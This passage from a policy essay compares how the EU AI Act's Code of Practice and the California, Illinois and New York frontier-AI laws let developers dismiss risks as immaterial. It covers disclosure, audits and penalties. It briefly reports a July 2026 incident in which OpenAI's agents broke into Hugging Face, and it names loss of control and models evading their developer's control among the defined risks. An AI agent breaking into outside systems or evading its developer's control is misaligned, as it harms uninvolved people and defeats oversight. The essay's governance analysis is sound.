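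The losses also fall on different people. An insurer that wrongly dismisses climate risk loses its own money first, and its policyholders suffer if it fails. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework would mostly fall on people with no connection to the company, as happened on a small scale to Hugging Face's staff. OpenAI's severity test does count deaths and damage anywhere, while an insurer asks what could change its own board's decisions. But a developer that misjudges a risk may bear only a small part of the harm, so it has less reason than an insurer to check its assessment.

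## What AI laws leave to the developer's own judgement

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, none of the duties described below applied yet. The EU and three American states have since made rules for frontier AI developers, and all of them leave part of the choice of risks to the company. Six questions show how much:

- Who decides which risks count?
- Is there a fixed list of risks?
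- Must a developer explain a finding that a risk does not matter?
- Who receives the explanation?
- Who checks it?
- What is the penalty?

As of December 2026, developers must follow the EU's and California's rules. New York's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028.

### The EU's four fixed risks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Article 55 requires these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not list them.

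The list is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts prepared the Code, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

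Every signatory has to assess four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory cannot screen these risks out in advance. For each one, it must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be before it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may well conclude that a risk is small, but only after doing this work. The PRA's approach to climate scenarios follows a similar order.

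Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks the Code lists, so a signatory cannot leave out persuasion, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework. For each risk, the signatory must also define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement if OpenAI relies on the Code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, may know more than the public, because signatories send it their full framework and need to publish only a summary.

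### The risks a developer finds for itself

A signatory must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. It first lists risks that its model could create in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives about a dozen examples, such as risks to public mental health, privacy, economic security and the environment. The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

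In that last decision, the developer applies a materiality screen. The Code limits the developer's freedom a little. Signatories must take into account serious incidents, near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel, so the Commission can bring a neglected risk to their attention. The Code's recitals also commit signatories to the precautionary principle where scientific evidence is too limited for a complete assessment.

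A developer can most easily exclude a risk using the test that it must be specific to the most advanced models. If older or weaker models cause the same harm, the developer can argue that the harm is not systemic, however serious it is. The test resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, except that the EU's baseline rises as models improve instead of staying fixed. On a literal reading, a danger that only the best models pose today could stop being systemic once ordinary models pose it too.

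The EU's screen is looser than OpenAI's in another respect, and so catches more risks. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility count towards a risk being systemic, but a slow or reversible harm can still qualify. For example, a signatory would have to consider the hypothetical AI-assisted fraud costing $30bn a year as a risk to economic security.

The signatory also has more freedom over the risks it identifies for itself. If measurable tiers do not suit such a risk, the signatory can use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable, since nobody has a good scale for something like the concentration of power, but it means that the least understood risks are judged by less precise criteria.

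### Models that resemble safe ones

A signatory to the Code can do less work on a new model if it judges the model "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for each risk separately. A model can serve as the reference if it went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or if its developer has completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

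The new model must then meet three conditions. The signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. And it has no known differences, such as in its design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

A signatory that meets these conditions does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to study it after the model's release. If the conditions hold for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the report updates it would otherwise send at least every six months for its most capable models. It still has to identify and analyse the risks itself, and explain in its report to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

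This is a sensible exemption, and it's better designed than most of the insurers' immateriality findings because the regulator receives the argument. Its weakness is that signatories may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The text doesn't prohibit using one exempted model as the reference for the next, so small steps could again add up to a large one. A careful signatory would keep comparing new models with the original one. If a reference model loses its status, the Code gives the signatory six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which is a long time for a frontier model to stay on the market with the lighter treatment.

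### What the Commission learns, and what it can do

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model, or within 15 business days afterwards if it sends an interim version first and the Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith. The report explains in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that. It includes the results of the relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office gets far more information than most insurance supervisors get about climate risk, and the random samples prevent the developer from choosing all the evidence. But the Office usually receives the report at release, which is too late to object before the model is out.

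The signatory does not have to report as much about a risk that it considered and then rejected. It must describe how it looked for risks, what it found, and any information relevant to understanding the results. A strict official might take that to include the rejected risks, but no measure expressly requires the signatory to list them or explain why it rejected them. An EU insurer, by contrast, has to explain to its supervisor why it found a risk immaterial.

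Signatories must also record the "key decisions" in their assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. This requirement has the same flaw as the PRA's arrangement for insurers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a developer cannot avoid it by refusing to sign the Code. According to the Code's preamble, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

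By early December the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them when a developer leaves out a risk. The ECB issued its binding decision against ABANCA about three years after its guide on climate risk. The Commission's legal position is also less clear on a risk that a developer rejected than on the four specified risks. It would probably have to argue that the rejected risk was systemic as the Act defines the term, whereas a signatory that did not assess cyberattacks would have broken an explicit commitment.

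### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500m. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

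- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Signatories must look for risks beyond those on the EU's list. California's list is both a minimum and a maximum, since SB 53 imposes no duties for dangers outside it. The frauds costing $30bn a year would fall outside California's list if they were many separate crimes, each far below $1bn. So would a campaign of mass persuasion in which the model did none of the three things. A cyberattack in which a person directs the model step by step doesn't seem to count either, however much the model helps, unless the model also evades someone's control.

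SB 53's definition still requires the developer to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The law does not say how, so this is a second point at which the developer can screen out risks as immaterial. The thresholds for deaths and damage leave the developer less discretion than an insurer has, but they do not specify how likely the harm must be.

The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators and the risks from its internal use of its models. The developer chooses the thresholds. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a catastrophic risk from its framework would therefore have to say so and give a reason, but one that never included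 it would not have to explain the omission.

Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Both requirements cover only assessments the developer has made, so if it has not assessed a particular risk, it has nothing to summarise.

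The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" of the state's attorney general. That is a fair description of how anyone would discover a risk that the developer had wrongly dismissed. But SB 53 makes tips more likely by protecting employees whose job covers the risk of serious incidents from retaliation if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, and by requiring large developers to let employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

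Incident reports are a weaker back-up. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition covers only events that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under SB 53 unless the agents had used deception to get round OpenAI's controls. The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

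### Auditors in Illinois and a new office in New York

Illinois has gone furthest towards involving outside parties. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and has the same ten subjects for the framework.

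Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must employ or contract with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a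 redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the legal requirements, which include having a framework, following it and publishing reports. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. But the General Assembly did not ask the auditor to decide whether the developer chose the right risks or thresholds. If a framework promises a yearly review of every kind of catastrophic risk, the auditor should report a company that skipped extortion, but a company that held the review and dismissed extortion after ten minutes' discussion has arguably complied.

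With a broader mandate, the auditor could criticise a poor assessment without disputing its conclusion, as the ECB did with ABANCA. An Illinois auditor could do something similar if developers' frameworks set standards for their own assessments, but this gives developers a reason to keep those standards vague.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its framework, transparency report and definition of catastrophic risk are identical to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones. Davis Wright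 Tremaine notes that the act has no protections for whistleblowers. Its most promising feature is a new office with the power to write rules, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers and already has experience with firms that assess their own risks. The office could perhaps ask developers to explain the risks they leave out.

Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, and California's maximum is $1m per violation. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. For a developer with revenue of $20bn a year, $1m is about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600m. A state could seek penalties for several violations, and a public lawsuit would hurt more than the fine, but fines alone are unlikely to change a large company's decision about which risks to study.

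### One dismissed risk, step by step

Suppose a developer has 100 million users, and some of its staff worry that long emotional conversations with its chatbot could seriously damage users' mental health. The developer follows 1,000 users for a year, finds no serious harm, and concludes that the risk is negligible.

The study is too small to support that conclusion. If the chatbot seriously harmed 1 user in 10,000 each year, it would harm 10,000 people a year, but a study of 1,000 users would still have about a 90% chance of finding nobody:

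0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

An outsider who saw the size of the study would quickly notice the problem, but whether anyone does depends on where the rules apply.

In the EU, a signatory has to draw on public mental health as an example when it compiles its list of risks, so the company should at least consider the risk. It then decides that the risk is not systemic, either because the study found nothing or because weaker chatbots cause similar harm. The AI Office receives a description of how the company looked for risks, which might mention mental health but need not include the study. If an official asks for the company's decision and reasons, the company has to provide them, and the official can contest them. The Commission could also order its own tests.

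Other outsiders can find out less. The Code's guarantees for independent evaluators cover only the systemic risks that the company has identified, so mental health researchers could not use them to get special access. They could still study the public version of the chatbot. The company's published summary would probably not mention the matter.

In California, nobody outside the company would learn of the finding through SB 53. The chatbot might injure 10,000 people, 200 times the threshold, but each injury would be a separate incident, and the chatbot would not be doing any of the three things in the definition. The company's framework would not have to mention the risk, so the attorney general could not use SB 53 to challenge the omission. Injured users might sue under other laws, but only after the harm.

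The same would be true in Illinois and New York, because they use the same definition. An Illinois auditor who came across the mental health study would have no reason to include it in a compliance report.

The outcome would be a little different if the company had dismissed a risk that the states do cover, such as its unsupervised AI agents carrying out a massive extortion scheme. Readers of its framework might notice that it had no threshold for this and ask why, but the company would not have to answer. Any public statement it did make could not be materially false or misleading, unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. A company that hid a bad test result could therefore face a penalty, while one that ran a weak test and believed the result might not. From 2028 an Illinois auditor might also see the weak test, and could mention it when assessing the company's internal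 controls.

### Should developers have this much discretion?

The best argument for discretion is that AI changes faster than laws do. The EU's list of four risks dates from July 2025, and a legislature's attempt to list every danger would soon be out of date. Starting by January 2027, California will review each year which models and companies its law should cover, but the review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. The EU Code's open-ended search for risks is useful because a developer can add a new danger to its own list without waiting for anyone else to act.

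Developers also know their models better than regulators do. They can see the training data and the test results, and often learn about a new capability months before the public does.

Full testing also takes time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, so a signatory that had to test a model fully for each of the Code's dozen or so examples of risks would need about 240 business days, or nearly a year for one team. Several teams could work at once, but evaluators with the right skills are scarce, and testing for unlikely dangers would leave them less time for likely ones. Developers, like insurers, therefore need some way to decide which risks are material enough to assess fully.

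These are good arguments for letting the developer make the first judgement, but they do not justify letting it keep its reasons private. A developer that has followed the EU's process has already thought about each risk, so a paragraph on each one it rejected would add only a few pages to a long report. If the technology changes quickly, the explanation should include what would make the developer reconsider. A developer can know its model well without knowing how lonely teenagers respond to it, so people with the relevant expertise need to see its reasoning.

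A more serious objection to requiring explanations is that they could discourage developers from looking for dangers. If a company recorded that it had considered a danger and dismissed it, anyone the danger later harmed could use that record in court. California's rules already create a similar incentive, because a developer that assesses less has less to report. Confidential reporting to the regulator would help, as would requiring developers to say which of the named areas they had not studied, so that saying nothing was no longer the safest choice. Explanations might also become standard paragraphs that nobody reads, as they might in insurance, but a regulator could at least compare them to see which developers have nothing to say about a danger that their competitors take seriously.

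### The regimes compared

| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | Illinois: SB 315 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which risks count? | The Code for four risks, the developer for the rest | The legislature defines them; the developer judges what is foreseeable and material | As in California | As in California |
| Is there a fixed list? | Yes, plus a duty to look for other risks | Yes, with no duty to look beyond it | As in California | As in California |
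| Must a developer explain a negative finding? | Yes for the four; not expressly for others | No, unless it removes a risk from its framework | As in California | No, unless the new office requires it |
| Who receives it? | The AI Office | The public, if the developer publishes a reason | The public, as in California; the auditor may see the files | The public, as in California |
| Who checks it? | The AI Office; outside evaluators for identified risks | The attorney general, if something prompts a case | An auditor, for compliance only, and the attorney general | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
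| What is the maximum penalty? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation |
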